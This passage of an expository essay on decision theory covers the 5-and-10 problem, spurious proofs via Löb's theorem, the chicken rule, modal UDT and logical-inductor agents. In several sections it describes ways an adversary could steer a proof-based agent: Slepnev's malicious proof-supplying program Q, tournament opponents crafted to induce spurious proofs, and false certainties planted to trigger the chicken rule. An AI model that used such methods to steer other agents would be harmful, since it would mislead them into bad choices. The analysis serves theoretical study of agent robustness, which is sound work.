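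Fallenstein traces the trouble to comparing acts. An agent that takes any act it can prove pays at least $7 doesn't need theorems about the other acts. To take the $5, it would need a proof that the $5 pays at least $7, and taking the $5 would show that proof to be wrong. This agent is safe, but someone has to choose the threshold, and with a threshold of $4 it could properly take the $5. Fallenstein adds that the problem remains for real agents, even though they can seldom prove that an act is the best one. A meliorizer never proves that either, and it still loses the $10.

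### What the derivation needs from the proof search

Line 3, that A takes the $5 if S is provable, holds for an agent that searches only for a proof of S. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* argues that it fails for an agent that acts on the first comparison it proves, whichever act that favours. Such an agent might find a proof favouring the $10 first and take the $10, even if S has a later proof. To derive line 3, PA would have to show that no proof favouring the $10 comes before the proof of S. The obvious way is to show that no provable statement has a shorter disproof, which PA cannot prove about itself. The post concludes that the derivation works only for an agent built to search for one arbitrary statement, and that it is not surprising if such an agent does badly.

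A commenter replied that the 5-and-10 problem tests how an agent reasons about an act it won't take, and is not tied to any one algorithm. An agent won't necessarily break down, and often you have to change its algorithm before you can run the test.

Löb's theorem doesn't make every agent that searches for proofs choose wrongly. When the choice is simply between a $5 and a $10 banknote, the direct proof that taking the $10 yields 10 is very short, so an agent that tries short proofs first will find it early. Slepnev's agent, which collects every proof up to L symbols before choosing, takes the $10 as soon as L is large enough to include that proof. An agent goes wrong when the direct proof is missing from the ones it compares, because it isn't looking for that proof, it stops too early, or the proof is too long.

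Slepnev was not satisfied with the limit L. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) he calls it a magic constant, because the designer cannot tell from the code of U how large it should be. Without the limit, the agent needs another stopping point, and it may stop at a silly implication before it reaches the serious one. Slepnev could not say exactly what makes an implication silly. A reader suggested that A = a → U = u is silly if the shortest way to prove it is to prove that A does not take a, or to prove U = u outright. The reply was that someone could change the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and the criterion would then fail in a similar way.

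### An agent that receives a bad proof

Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs could be a problem, and others asked for a concrete example. Slepnev gave one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). His agent checks a proof P supplied from outside instead of searching for proofs itself. If P is a valid proof that some act is best, the agent takes that act, and otherwise it decides in its own way.

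A fixed proof P can't make claims about what A does when given P, because P would have to contain itself. Slepnev therefore adds a program Q that produces the proof, and the proof refers to Q. With banknotes in place of his numbered acts, the programs are:

```
U():
    if A(Q()) is 5:  return 5
    else:            return 10

A(P):
    if P is a valid proof that, for some act a and payoff u,
       taking a gives exactly u and not taking a gives at most u:
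        return a
    else:
        decide some other way

Q():
    go through all proofs until one proves X
    return that proof
```

X is the statement that taking the $5 gives exactly 5 and not taking it gives at most 5. If X is provable, Q finds a proof, A verifies it, and A takes the $5. The first half of X is then true because U returns 5, and the second half is vacuously true because A takes the $5. This argument can be carried out in PA from the code, so PA proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves X, and A takes the $5.

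Rival proofs are not a concern here, because Q skips every proof except a proof of X. The agent A is quite reasonable apart from its trust in valid proofs. Slepnev concludes that such an agent can't rely on just any source of valid arguments, since valid arguments can lead it to take any action.

Q is malicious, but he shows that a searcher could also behave badly by accident. Suppose U does a long calculation before it returns 10. The honest proof that the $10 is better now has to work through the whole calculation. The spurious proof stays about as short as before, because it doesn't involve the calculation's result. A designer might sensibly have the search start with the acts likely to have short proofs, and the agent would then find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation returns 0 instead, the $5 really is better, and the agent may take it because of the same spurious proof.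 So a good result in one test doesn't show that the agent reasoned well.

The danger may also come from the environment. *Decision Theories* describes a hypothetical tournament in which programs play games and can read each other's code. Someone who knew your program's code in advance might write an opponent that makes your program find spurious proofs against every move except the one they want it to make. The post cites another forum member's proof that a game with malicious code can mislead an agent whose own proof search is sound.

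### Searches of limited length

Real programs can't search forever. If the meliorizer only checks proofs of at most k symbols, it may miss a proof of S, so line 3 no longer follows from its code. The code implies only that A takes the $5 if S has a proof of at most k symbols. Löb's theorem does not apply to this weaker statement, so we might hope the problem goes away.

It doesn't go away, because of a theorem in Critch (2016), *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Take a statement p(k) about a program with limit k, and a computable function f that grows fast enough. Suppose the proof system proves, for all k at once, that

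if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k).

Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some number. Let p(k) be the statement S about a meliorizer with limit k. The premise follows from the meliorizer's code by the same steps as before, so S has a proof for every large enough k. One general proof covers all these values of k, and applying it to a particular agent only requires writing down k, which takes about log k symbols in binary. The whole proof therefore fits easily within the agent's limit when k is large.

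So a meliorizer does worse with more computing power. It finds nothing and takes the $10 if its limit is very small, but finds the spurious proof and takes the $5 if its limit is large enough.

Critch's example is the pair of programs, described earlier, that cooperate by Löb's theorem. With a small limit both give up and defect, but with a large one they cooperate. He reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen asked the question got it wrong at first. A journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch 2019), applies the result to proof systems with limited resources, such as software that verifies other software. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch writes that infinite computing power is therefore not the cause of the odd behaviour, and that he suspects it could appear in reasoning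 systems that don't use formal logic.

The bounded theorem still needs a premise like line 3, so it is not a problem for an agent that finds the honest proof first and acts on it. However, it shows that a time limit alone is not enough to keep an agent safe.

### Why people take the $10

Konstantin Surkov, in a comment that also appears under Demski and Garrabrant's forum post, questioned why the problem is difficult. He argued that people reason about their own actions and still take the $10 without any trouble, and asked which part of human decision-making we can't formalise.

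Demski says the choice is easy if you can separate yourself from the world and think only about the external consequences. It gets harder once you include yourself. If you know that you will take the $10, you may find it difficult to imagine taking the $5, because it isn't the sort of thing you would do. You might conclude that you would have to be blind to take it. This absurd conclusion does no harm, because it is about an act you were going to avoid anyway. The confusion harms only an agent that takes the $5 and is wrong about what would happen if it took the $10. Demski thinks it would be hard for a person to get into that position but fairly easy for a formal reasoner, particularly one that reasons about itself the same way it reasons about everything else.

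His answer seems right, but it doesn't explain how people make the separation. People also can't read their own source code, and they have no proof that they will take the $5. Their example shows that some way of choosing gets the $10, which nobody disputed, but it doesn't give the designer of A a procedure to write down.

Another commenter, on *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, said that an agent which takes the $5 is not a money-maximiser, and could learn this by observing its own actions. That is a fair description of the failed agent, but its designer was trying to write a money-maximiser, and its code selected the act with the higher proved payoff.

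### Hiding the source code

The spurious proof depends on line 3, which PA derives from A's code, so an obvious remedy is to stop A's prover from reasoning about A.

A mild version forbids the prover to use "A outputs 5" as a step. *Decision Theories* rejects this because the same fact can appear in another form. Statements about numbers can encode statements about programs, and no program can recognise every encoding of its own prover. A much simpler rewording may also get around the rule. In the comments on the forum post, Garrabrant imagines a prover that can't prove "I take 5" but does prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which is enough to complete the argument.

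Garrabrant also gives an example in which the agent reasons about its own choice through a twin. The two run identical code, each faces the banknotes, and a checker gives both nothing if they choose differently. Garrabrant was replying to a proposal in which the agent always leaves itself a vanishingly small chance of taking the other note, so that it never treats its own action as settled. Such an agent can still prove things about its twin. It can prove that the two always match, which makes the $10 worth 10. If it also proves that the twin takes the $5, the $10 is worth 0. If the agent takes the $5 whenever its proofs conflict in this way, then a proof that both take the $5 would lead both to take it, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

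A stricter version leaves A's code out of the prover's axioms altogether. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggests something close to this. For each act, the agent considers a copy of itself that takes that act in the present decision and otherwise behaves as the original would, then chooses the act whose copy provably does best. A commenter agreed that this seems to solve the problem, but said it does so by restoring a barrier between the decision process and everything else.

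The barrier does no harm with the banknotes, and it needn't do any in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, because U calls A by name and the proofs don't depend on what is inside A. It can do harm when the other copy of A is written differently. Suppose A plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program in another language that always gives the same output as A. With both programs' code, PA may be able to prove that the outputs match, so that A gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Without A's code, PA can't prove that. At best it can prove what the other program does, without connecting this to A's output, and then A gets 1 more by defecting whatever the other program does. A therefore defects, as a CDT agent would, the other program does too, and each gets 1. Similarly, *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes another fix for the problem but accepts that agents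 which can read each other's code may fail to coordinate.

This gives up the main attraction of choosing by proof. Soares and Fallenstein like the method because nobody has to tell the agent where it is in the environment. A proof about what follows from A's output accounts for every place where that output matters, including places the designer overlooked. If A is a sealed box, somebody has to mark all those places first, which is also the difficulty with replacing A by a constant inside U.

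Demski and Garrabrant call sealed agents dualistic. They sit outside their environment, affect it only through fixed channels, and don't usually reason about themselves. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that can do well in any computable environment but is not itself computable, so it could never be part of such an environment. Such an agent doesn't run into the 5-and-10 problem, but it can't serve as a model for A, because it has to be larger than its environment and A is a program inside U.

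A better approach would keep A's code available but prevent the prover from working out A's output before A chooses. Garrabrant considered giving the agent a proof system that can't prove what the agent does, and asked how to build one. He suggested starting with the chicken rule, which has the agent do whatever it proves it won't do.

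## The chicken rule: taking the act you prove you will not take

The chicken rule changes A but not its prover. Before A compares any payoffs, it checks for each act whether PA proves that A won't take it. If PA proves this about some act, A takes that act at once.

Nesov found the rule in April 2011, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". That December Slepnev put it at the top of the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*:

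```
A():
    for each act a:
        if PA proves "A ≠ a":
            return a
    for each act a:
        find a payoff u such that PA proves "A = a → U = u"
        if there is none, give up
    return the act with the highest payoff found
```

A uses a halting oracle to check whether PA proves each statement, so it needs no limit on proof length. Slepnev calls the first loop "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

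The rule makes an agent drink the poison if it proves it won't, but the first loop never returns an act as long as PA proves nothing false. The loop matters only because PA can prove things about A's code, including what A would do if it found such a proof.

### Why PA can't rule out an act

Suppose A checks the $5 first, and suppose PA proves that A doesn't take it.

1. PA proves A ≠ 5.
2. A proof is a finite string that PA can check, so PA also proves that this proof exists, which is □(A ≠ 5).
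3. By the first loop, if □(A ≠ 5) then A returns 5. PA can derive this from the code, so PA proves A = 5.
4. PA has now proved both A ≠ 5 and A = 5, so PA is inconsistent.

If PA is consistent, then, it has no proof that A leaves the $5.

The $10 case comes later in the loop and needs a slightly stronger assumption. If PA proves A ≠ 10, it also proves □(A ≠ 10). By the code, A must then return either 5 in the first check or 10 in the second. Since PA proves that A doesn't return 10, it also proves that the first check succeeded, and so that □(A ≠ 5) holds. Steps 2 to 4, carried out inside PA, then prove that PA is inconsistent. This isn't a contradiction, because a consistent system can wrongly prove itself inconsistent. But the theorem is false, so we can rule it out by assuming that PA is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements. Slepnev's post originally had "inconsistent"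 at this point, and he changed it to "unsound" after a reader objected.

PA can't prove its own soundness, so A can't complete this argument and never proves that its first loop will find no proof.

### What happens to the spurious proof

The derivation in the previous section depended on its third line, which says that A takes the $5 if S is provable, where S is the statement that the $5 yields 5 and the $10 yields 0. Suppose that agent now starts with the chicken rule and checks the $10 first. From the code of U, PA proves A = 10 → U = 10. If S is provable, PA also proves A = 10 → U = 0. U can't return both 10 and 0, so PA proves A ≠ 10, and the chicken rule makes A take the $10 instead of the $5.

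The third line is now "if S is provable, A takes the $10". Taking the $10 makes S false, so PA can no longer show that S's provability implies S, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. S can't be proved in some other way either, because any proof of S would give a proof that A leaves the $10.

The same reasoning rules out a proof of a false payoff for any act. In Newcomb's problem, PA proves that taking one box yields 1,000,000. If PA also proved that taking one box yields 42, it would prove that A doesn't take one box, and PA has no proof of that. Each act therefore has at most one provable payoff, and A can stop at the first one it finds. Slepnev no longer needs the magic constant L or a definition of a silly implication.

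Slepnev's agent still gives up when an act has no provable payoff. A reader suggested that the agent should instead count such acts as worth 0 and continue. Slepnev agreed that this would run, but he didn't want to call the result optimal because these cases often come from games between players with different interests, and he had no good solution for those games.

### The worlds in which A takes the other note

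If PA doesn't prove A ≠ 5, then we can add A = 5 to the axioms of PA without contradiction. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent set of axioms has a *model*, a structure in which all of them hold, so PA has a model in which A takes the $5. If PA proves A = 5 → U = 5, then U returns 5 in every such model. The implication is therefore no longer vacuous from the agent's point of view, even though A actually takes the $10.

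Nesov was at first excited by this, because it seemed to turn any formal theory of the world into one consistent theory for each act. Then he noticed an easier way to get the same thing, which is to replace A with an equivalent program that PA can't analyse. But that requires finding every copy of A in the world, which a decision procedure was supposed to do for you. The chicken rule is more useful because A makes itself opaque to PA, wherever its copies are.

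A really takes the $10, so any model in which it takes the $5 must differ from ordinary arithmetic somewhere. If A checks the $5 first, the model differs by containing a "proof" of A ≠ 5, encoded by a "number" larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. In that model, the chicken rule makes A take the $5. So when A considers taking the $5, it is considering worlds in which it has just proved that it won't. This is harmless with ordinary banknotes, because U pays 5 in those worlds too.

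### Agents written in provability logic

A halting oracle is a strong assumption, but we can avoid it for small problems by using Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL). *A primer on provability logic* explains that GL is ordinary propositional logic plus the provability box. Researchers at MIRI first used it for programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma with access to each other's code, and Slepnev then formulated proof-based UDT in it. A *modal agent* is an agent whose act we can define by a formula in which the act and the payoffs appear only inside boxes. The agent can therefore use proofs about U but can't run U, although U may run the agent.

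*Modal UDT* is the proof-based UDT of the previous section written as formulas of this kind. It goes through the payoffs from best to worst. In the 5-and-10 problem, let T be the statement "A takes the $10", so U = 10 exactly when T is true.

- A first asks whether taking the $5 provably yields 10. This is □(not T → T), which is the same as □T. If the answer is yes, A takes the $5.
- Otherwise A asks whether taking the $10 provably yields 10. This is □(T → T), which always holds, so A takes the $10.

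Putting the two together gives

T ↔ not □T.

A takes the $10 if and only if PA doesn't prove that it will. This makes "A takes the $10" a Gödel sentence, the kind Gödel used to show that arithmetic is incomplete, and PA can prove that it is equivalent to the consistency of PA. So if PA is consistent, A takes the $10, but PA, A's own proof system, can't prove that it will. Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom makes the proof immediate.

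A definition like this one, where T depends on its own provability, always has a solution in GL that doesn't mention T. GL is also decidable, so a program can determine whether any given formula is a theorem. If there are finitely many acts and payoffs, a computer with no oracle can therefore work out what a modal agent does.

### Does the agent need the rule?

Modal UDT has no chicken clause, yet it gets the $10. *A simple approach to 5-and-10* describes another agent without one. The agent considers tables that give a payoff for each act, collects every table that it can prove correct for its own act, and takes the act with the highest payoff in any of them. The true table, 5 for the $5 and 10 for the $10, is among them. The agent would take the $5 only if some proved table gave the $5 a payoff of at least 10. But it would then get 5, so PA would have proved something false. Slepnev replied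 that he and others had also worked out, some time after 2011, that the chicken rule wasn't needed.

Modal UDT and the collector of tables behave this way without an explicit chicken rule. As the previous section showed, if PA proved that modal UDT won't take some act, the agent would take it, or another act that looked equally good. The collector of tables does the same, because a proof that it doesn't take an act would let it prove tables with any payoff for that act, including the highest. These agents may still find a spurious proof about an act they reject, but only when they are getting the best possible payoff anyway.

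Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, argues that an agent of this type can't avoid the behaviour. The agent has finitely many acts, and PA can prove each act's true payoff from the code of U. For each act, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and uses the oracle to find the first one that PA proves the act yields. It then takes the act with the highest payoff found this way. The lists are part of the agent's code, so PA can reason about their order.

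Whatever the lists look like, the agent records either an act's true payoff or the first payoff on its list. If PA proves a false payoff for an act, it proves that the agent doesn't take the act, so it also proves every payoff for that act, including the first on the list.

Now suppose the list for the $10 starts with 0 and the list for the $5 starts with 5. PA proves that if it is provable that A doesn't take the $10, then A records 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, so it takes the $5 instead of the $10. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that A doesn't take the $10, and A ends up with the $5. The argument doesn't depend on the true value of the $10 note, so A would also leave it if it were worth a million dollars.

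The remedy is to start every list with a payoff at least as high as any possible one, or with a formal symbol for infinity. PA can prove that an act pays infinity only by proving that A doesn't take it. A would then record infinity for that act and take either it or another act with the same record, so PA would have proved something false. Asking about infinity first is another form of the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best available payoff whatever the true payoffs are.

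A later, more general version of the theorem drops the lists. It covers any agent that always halts, has finitely many acts, and learns about U only by asking the oracle which act provably leads to which payoff. Suppose the agent would not take some act if it learned that it provably won't. PA can prove this from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent doesn't take the act. This argument doesn't depend on the act's payoff, so there is a simple U in which the act has a very high payoff and the agent doesn't take it.

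These theorems apply to agents that have an oracle and reason only by proof. They are also about guarantees that hold for all possible payoffs, so an agent without the rule can still do well on a particular problem. Within those limits, I think they settle the matter better than the fact that modal UDT has no chicken clause.

### Fair problems and the optimality result

How well modal UDT does in general depends on which problems count, because one can easily write a U that rewards agents for having a certain line in their code. The theory therefore covers only fair problems, in which the payoff depends on what the agent does and not on how it decided. Formally, a problem is fair, or *provably extensional*, if for any two agents GL proves that if they take the same act, they get the same payoff.

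For every fair problem, we can add a true statement to PA so that modal UDT, searching for proofs in the extended system, gets the best payoff any agent could get. In a fair problem each act has one fixed payoff, so we add the table of acts and payoffs as an axiom. The agent can then prove that the best act yields the best payoff. It can't stop earlier at a proof that some act yields more, because it would take that act and get a payoff that no agent can get.

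*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports a simplification by Benja Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff that removes most of the worry that adding the answer as an axiom looks like cheating. The agent doesn't need a special axiom for each problem, only a strong enough consistency axiom: that PA is consistent, that PA with this added is consistent too, and so on. With enough of these steps, the extended system proves or disproves every formula of GL that has no free variables, including the ones that describe the payoffs. Fallenstein also checked that the result should hold for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

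The result doesn't provide one agent that is best on every problem. For any decision procedure, we can write a U that computes what that procedure would do in that same problem and rewards only agents that do something else. This problem is fair by the definition above, and the procedure always fails it, although a program that simply returns the other act succeeds. A version of modal UDT with stronger axioms can also succeed, but it fails a similar problem built against it.

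Some problems that look fair aren't provably extensional. Suppose the $5 pays 5, and the $10 pays 10 unless PA proves that A doesn't take it, in which case it pays 0. PA proves nothing false, so every agent that takes the $10 gets 10, but PA can't prove this. A program that always returns 10 gets 10, while modal UDT and Slepnev's agent both take the $5 because of the strange models described earlier. Suppose PA proves that A takes the $10 only if PA proves that A won't. Then PA also proves that the $10 pays 0 if A takes it, so comparing payoffs never leads A to take it, and only the chicken rule could. PA therefore proves that if this statement is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves the statement. So the $10 pays 0 in every model of PA in which A takes it. A stronger proof system solves this problem, but we can write the same problem for that system. The Troll Bridge problem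 relies on a similar weakness.

A may also be unable to prove any payoff if U contains a second agent with its own oracle. A can't prove that this oracle won't answer yes to every question, because it would do so if PA were inconsistent. In the discussion under *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, Slepnev calls modal UDT "single player only" and says our world looks more like a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that follow simple local rules, than a formula of modal logic.

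### Making the agent do what it is sure it won't

The chicken rule is safe only if everything A proves is true. Suppose a designer is confident that A will never take the $5 and adds this to A's axioms. A can now prove in one line that it won't take the $5, so the rule makes it take the $5. An agent without the rule might not be harmed by a false axiom about itself.

An opponent can therefore make A take an act by making A certain that it won't. The EDT agent in an earlier section that refused to consider acts of probability zero had a similar defect, except that whoever supplied its beliefs could steer it by ruling out all the other acts.

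Nobody can trigger the chicken rule with a proof in PA, because A checks its proofs and there is no valid proof that A leaves an act. A malicious program like Slepnev's Q would search for one forever. This protects an agent that knows only arithmetic and the code of U, but an agent that also learns from observation has to accept statements that PA doesn't prove. If a trusted predictor announces that A won't take the $5, and A treats the announcement as an axiom, the rule makes A take the $5. A arguably shouldn't have been certain, since the announcement turned out to be false. But then A's safety depends on never being wrongly certain about its own acts, and that mistake has worse consequences under the rule than most others. The version of the rule for probabilities, where A takes any act whose probability falls too low, has the same problem.

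Benson-Tilsen defends the rule as unavoidable for these agents but is uneasy about it, because it seems to make the agent deliberately sabotage its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the clause. The first loop never returns anything, so it looks like dead code, but deleting it would let the spurious proofs back in. Extending the rule to probabilities isn't straightforward. In a framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues for assigning probabilities to logical statements, a rule of taking any act that has probability 0 may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

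Benson-Tilsen suggests that the difficulty may come from letting agents know every logical consequence of their beliefs. An agent that needs time to work out those consequences could be unsure of its own act without a special rule. To do this, it needs sensible probabilities for statements it hasn't yet proved.

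## Logical inductors: learned probabilities about one's own output

A proof search either finds a proof within its limit or doesn't. Levine points out that this is a problem for programs that cooperate by proving that their opponent cooperates. Against an unfamiliar opponent, such a program may need to estimate how likely cooperation is before it has a proof, and a failed search doesn't provide that estimate. The agents of the last two sections have the same problem. If U runs a long computation before it returns a payoff, an agent without a halting oracle records no payoff, even if a thousand similar computations have all ended the same way.

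One trivial way to turn a proof search into probabilities is to give every statement probability 0 until the prover proves it and 1 afterwards. In the limit, every theorem gets 1 and everything else gets 0. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) mentions this method to show that being right in the limit is easy. But an agent that has to choose today needs probabilities that become sensible well before the proofs are found.

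### A market in logical statements

Each day n, the algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for each of a growing collection of statements. A share in statement S pays $1 if S is true and nothing if it is false, so we can read a price of 0.75 as a probability of 75%. We write Pₙ(S) for the price of S on day n.

A slow theorem prover, the *deductive process*, runs alongside the market and publishes a growing list of proved statements. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

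The *traders* are programs. On day n, a trader reads every price up to and including that day's and issues orders to buy and sell. It must be efficient, meaning its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. For example, a trader may buy less and less as a price rises towards 0.5, but it may not jump from buying to selling at exactly 0.5.

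A trader may hold shares in statements that nobody has settled yet, so Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the market if these values, over all days and all assignments, never fall below some fixed amount but rise without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

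Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears on the list, on day t, the trader could in principle lose the 50 cents it has spent each day. From day t on, every share is certainly worth $1, and the trader gains another 50 cents each day without end. It never risked more than t/2 dollars, so it exploits the market, which is therefore not a logical inductor.

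A trader can also profit from statements that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "S or T" but proves neither S nor T. Ten shares of S at 20 cents and ten of T at 30 cents cost $5. Once "S or T" is on the list, every remaining assignment makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least $10 in total.

A logical inductor can have unreasonable prices on any finite number of days. For example, we could set every price to 0 on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor, because traders could make only a limited profit from that day.

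### Setting the prices

The market must set prices that traders can't exploit, even though the traders' orders depend on those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues resolve this circularity by requiring the orders to vary continuously with the prices. Their proof uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the traders would buy and lowers the price of whatever they would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the orders vary continuously, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the traders buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, so they can't profit. A brute-force search finds prices close enough to these that the trades on day n gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which adds up to at most $1 over all days.

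This deals with one trader, but there are infinitely many. The algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders, limits each one's losses to a budget, and adds their orders together into one combined trader, giving weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ to trader k with budget b. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, and the prices prevent that.

The weights work like starting wealth. Trader 1 gets half of the total, and the order of the list is arbitrary. The argument works for any division that gives every trader some weight, so one trader may begin with nearly all the money.

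The procedure is computable without an oracle, but far too slow to use. It also doesn't direct its computation toward particular questions, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long they take to hold.

### Learning a pattern before proving it

Suppose a slow program F returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, and PA can't prove that it always does. For each n, the statement "F(n) is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down, and PA can prove it by running F, but this may take until long after day n.

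Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any sequence of theorems that an efficient program can write down, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. If the price were below 0.9 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy a share, wait until the theorem is proved, collect at least 10 cents of profit and start again. It would never risk more than $1, and its gains would have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of them.

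Similar trades keep related prices consistent. If an agent outputs either 5 or 10 each day, exactly one of "it outputs 5" and "it outputs 10" is true, so the sum of the two prices tends to 1 even if nobody can predict the output. When no efficient method finds a pattern, as is presumably the case for very late digits of π, the price approaches the fraction of such statements that are true.

For any computable function f, the market's price on day n for "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1 as n grows. The price of "PA is consistent" converges to something strictly between 0 and 1, because PA can neither prove nor refute it. So an inductor can assign probability near 1 to the claim that a search of any given computable length will find no contradiction, which the agents in the previous section could not prove.

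These guarantees apply to long sequences of statements and don't cover any single day, so a designer has to give the agent a long series of similar decisions to use them. Below, Aₙ is the agent that chooses on day n using that day's prices, and Uₙ is its payoff.

### Prices of statements about prices

The market is itself a program, so PA can express statements about its prices, such as "the price of S on day n is above 0.7". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the market comes to price these statements correctly. Let Sₙ be a sequence of statements that is quick to write down, and let a and b be two bounds. If the price Pₙ(Sₙ) is between a and b by at least a small margin, the price of "Pₙ(Sₙ) is between a and b" on day n is close to 1. If Pₙ(Sₙ) is outside the bounds by at least that margin, the price of that statement is close to 0. The margin and the error shrink towards zero as n grows.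 The theorem guarantees nothing when Pₙ(Sₙ) is within the margin of a bound.

Today's price of Sₙ also tends to equal the market's expectation of its price on any later day f(n), provided f is not too hard to compute. If the expected price next month is 0.9, today's price is about 0.9. An agent that uses today's prices therefore has no reason to think that more computing would move them in a direction it could predict.

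This isn't yet trust. In their shorter paper of 2017, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that gives S a probability of 0.5 and is certain that it will later react insanely, moving to 0 if S is true and to 1 if S is false. Its average later probability is 0.5, so it passes the test, although it expects its later self to be wrong every time. A stronger theorem rules this out for logical inductors. Very roughly,

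P_now(S | P_later(S) > p) ≥ p.

A logical inductor assigns S a probability of at least p now, conditional on its later probability for S being above p. Löb's theorem shows that PA cannot trust its own proofs in this way. A logical inductor can, because the trust concerns high confidence instead of proof, and because the self-trust theorem gives the inductor only approximate information about its later probabilities.

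The blurring is necessary because a theorem with a sharp cutoff would be false. Let S be the sentence "the later price of S is below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, S is false, so today's price for S conditional on that should be near 0, and in the market it is.

### A statement about its own price

Let χₙ be a statement that is true exactly when Pₙ(χₙ) < p, that is, when the market prices it below p on day n. We can write such statements using Gödel's methods. Take p = 0.8.

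- Suppose the price were 0.7 or less on infinitely many days. On those days χₙ would be true, and a trader that bought a share each time would gain at least 30 cents.
- Suppose the price were 0.9 or more on infinitely many days. On those days χₙ would be false, and a trader that sold a share each time would gain at least 90 cents.

Either trader would exploit the market, and the same argument works for any fixed distance from 0.8. So the price tends to 0.8, and in general it tends to p.

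χₙ is then true if the price is very slightly below 0.8 and false otherwise. The traders can't profit from such a small difference because their orders vary continuously with the price. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.8, there would be no price at which the market could settle. If the fraction of the χₙ that are true converges, it converges to 0.8, so the price also matches how often the statements are true.

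Garrabrant and colleagues imagine that a friend with a precise brain scanner asks you how likely this claim is: "You will give this claim a probability below 80% at 10 a.m. tomorrow." If you become confident that the claim is true, you should expect the scanner to read above 80%, which would make the claim false. If you become confident that it is false, your probability falls below 80%, which would make it true. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will read.

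SPITE, from the opening section, does the opposite of whatever PREDICT returns. Suppose a similar program reads the market on day n and takes the $10 exactly when the price of "it takes the $10" is below 0.5. That statement is then χₙ with p = 0.5, so its price tends to 0.5. The program would still falsify any definite forecast, but a price of 0.5 isn't one, and no efficient bettor can make unlimited money against it. A coin-tossing PREDICT did about as well, but somebody had to choose the coin's probability. The market price tends to the right probability without anyone choosing it, and would tend to 0.8 if the program's threshold were 0.8.

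The price gives almost no information about what the program will do on a particular day. After day n, anyone who computes Pₙ exactly can work out what the program does on that day, and the market price will later move to 0 or 1. These accurate forecasts of a contrary program come too late for the program to read.

Suppose instead that the program takes the $10 exactly when the price of "it takes the $10" is above 0.5. If the price is always near 1, the program always takes the $10, and if the price is always near 0, it never does. The price is right in both cases and no trader can profit, so the condition on traders doesn't decide between them. Which one we get may depend on which traders had money at the start.

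### An agent that reads the prices

To choose between acts, an agent needs expected payoffs as well as probabilities. Suppose the payoff U is always between 0 and 1. On day n, the market's expected value for U is the average price of the n statements "U > 0", "U > 1/n", and so on up to "U > (n − 1)/n". For example, if the prices on day 10 reflect certainty that U is 0.5, the five statements from "U > 0" to "U > 0.4" have price 1 and the other five have price 0, so the average is 0.5.

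The expected payoff given an act is calculated from conditional prices. As with conditional probabilities, Pₙ(S | T) is the price of "S and T" divided by the price of T. Garrabrant and colleagues cap this ratio at 1, because the market may at first price "S and T" higher than T. For example, if "S and T" is priced at 0.12 and T at 0.01, the uncapped ratio is 12. They also set Pₙ(S | T) to 1 when Pₙ(T) is 0, which simplifies their proofs.

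Logical inductor decision theory (LIDT) takes the act with the highest expected payoff given that act. In the 5-and-10 problem, let Uₙ = Aₙ/10, so that the $5 pays 0.5 and the $10 pays 1. Write Eₙ for the market's expected value on day n. The agent is:

```
A_n():
    if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10):
        return 5
    else:
        return 10
```

This is EDT with the market's prices as the agent's beliefs. The agent doesn't simulate itself, because the market sets the day's prices without running Aₙ, and Aₙ then reads them.

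If the market prices "Aₙ = 5" at exactly 0, the convention for zero prices makes every conditional price given the $5 equal to 1, so the $5 has the highest possible expected payoff. The convention thus acts as an accidental chicken rule, but it offers little protection because a price slightly above 0 doesn't trigger it.

We would like Aₙ to take the $10 on all but a few days, but Garrabrant showed in 2017 that the definition of a logical inductor doesn't guarantee this.

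### The wealthy trader

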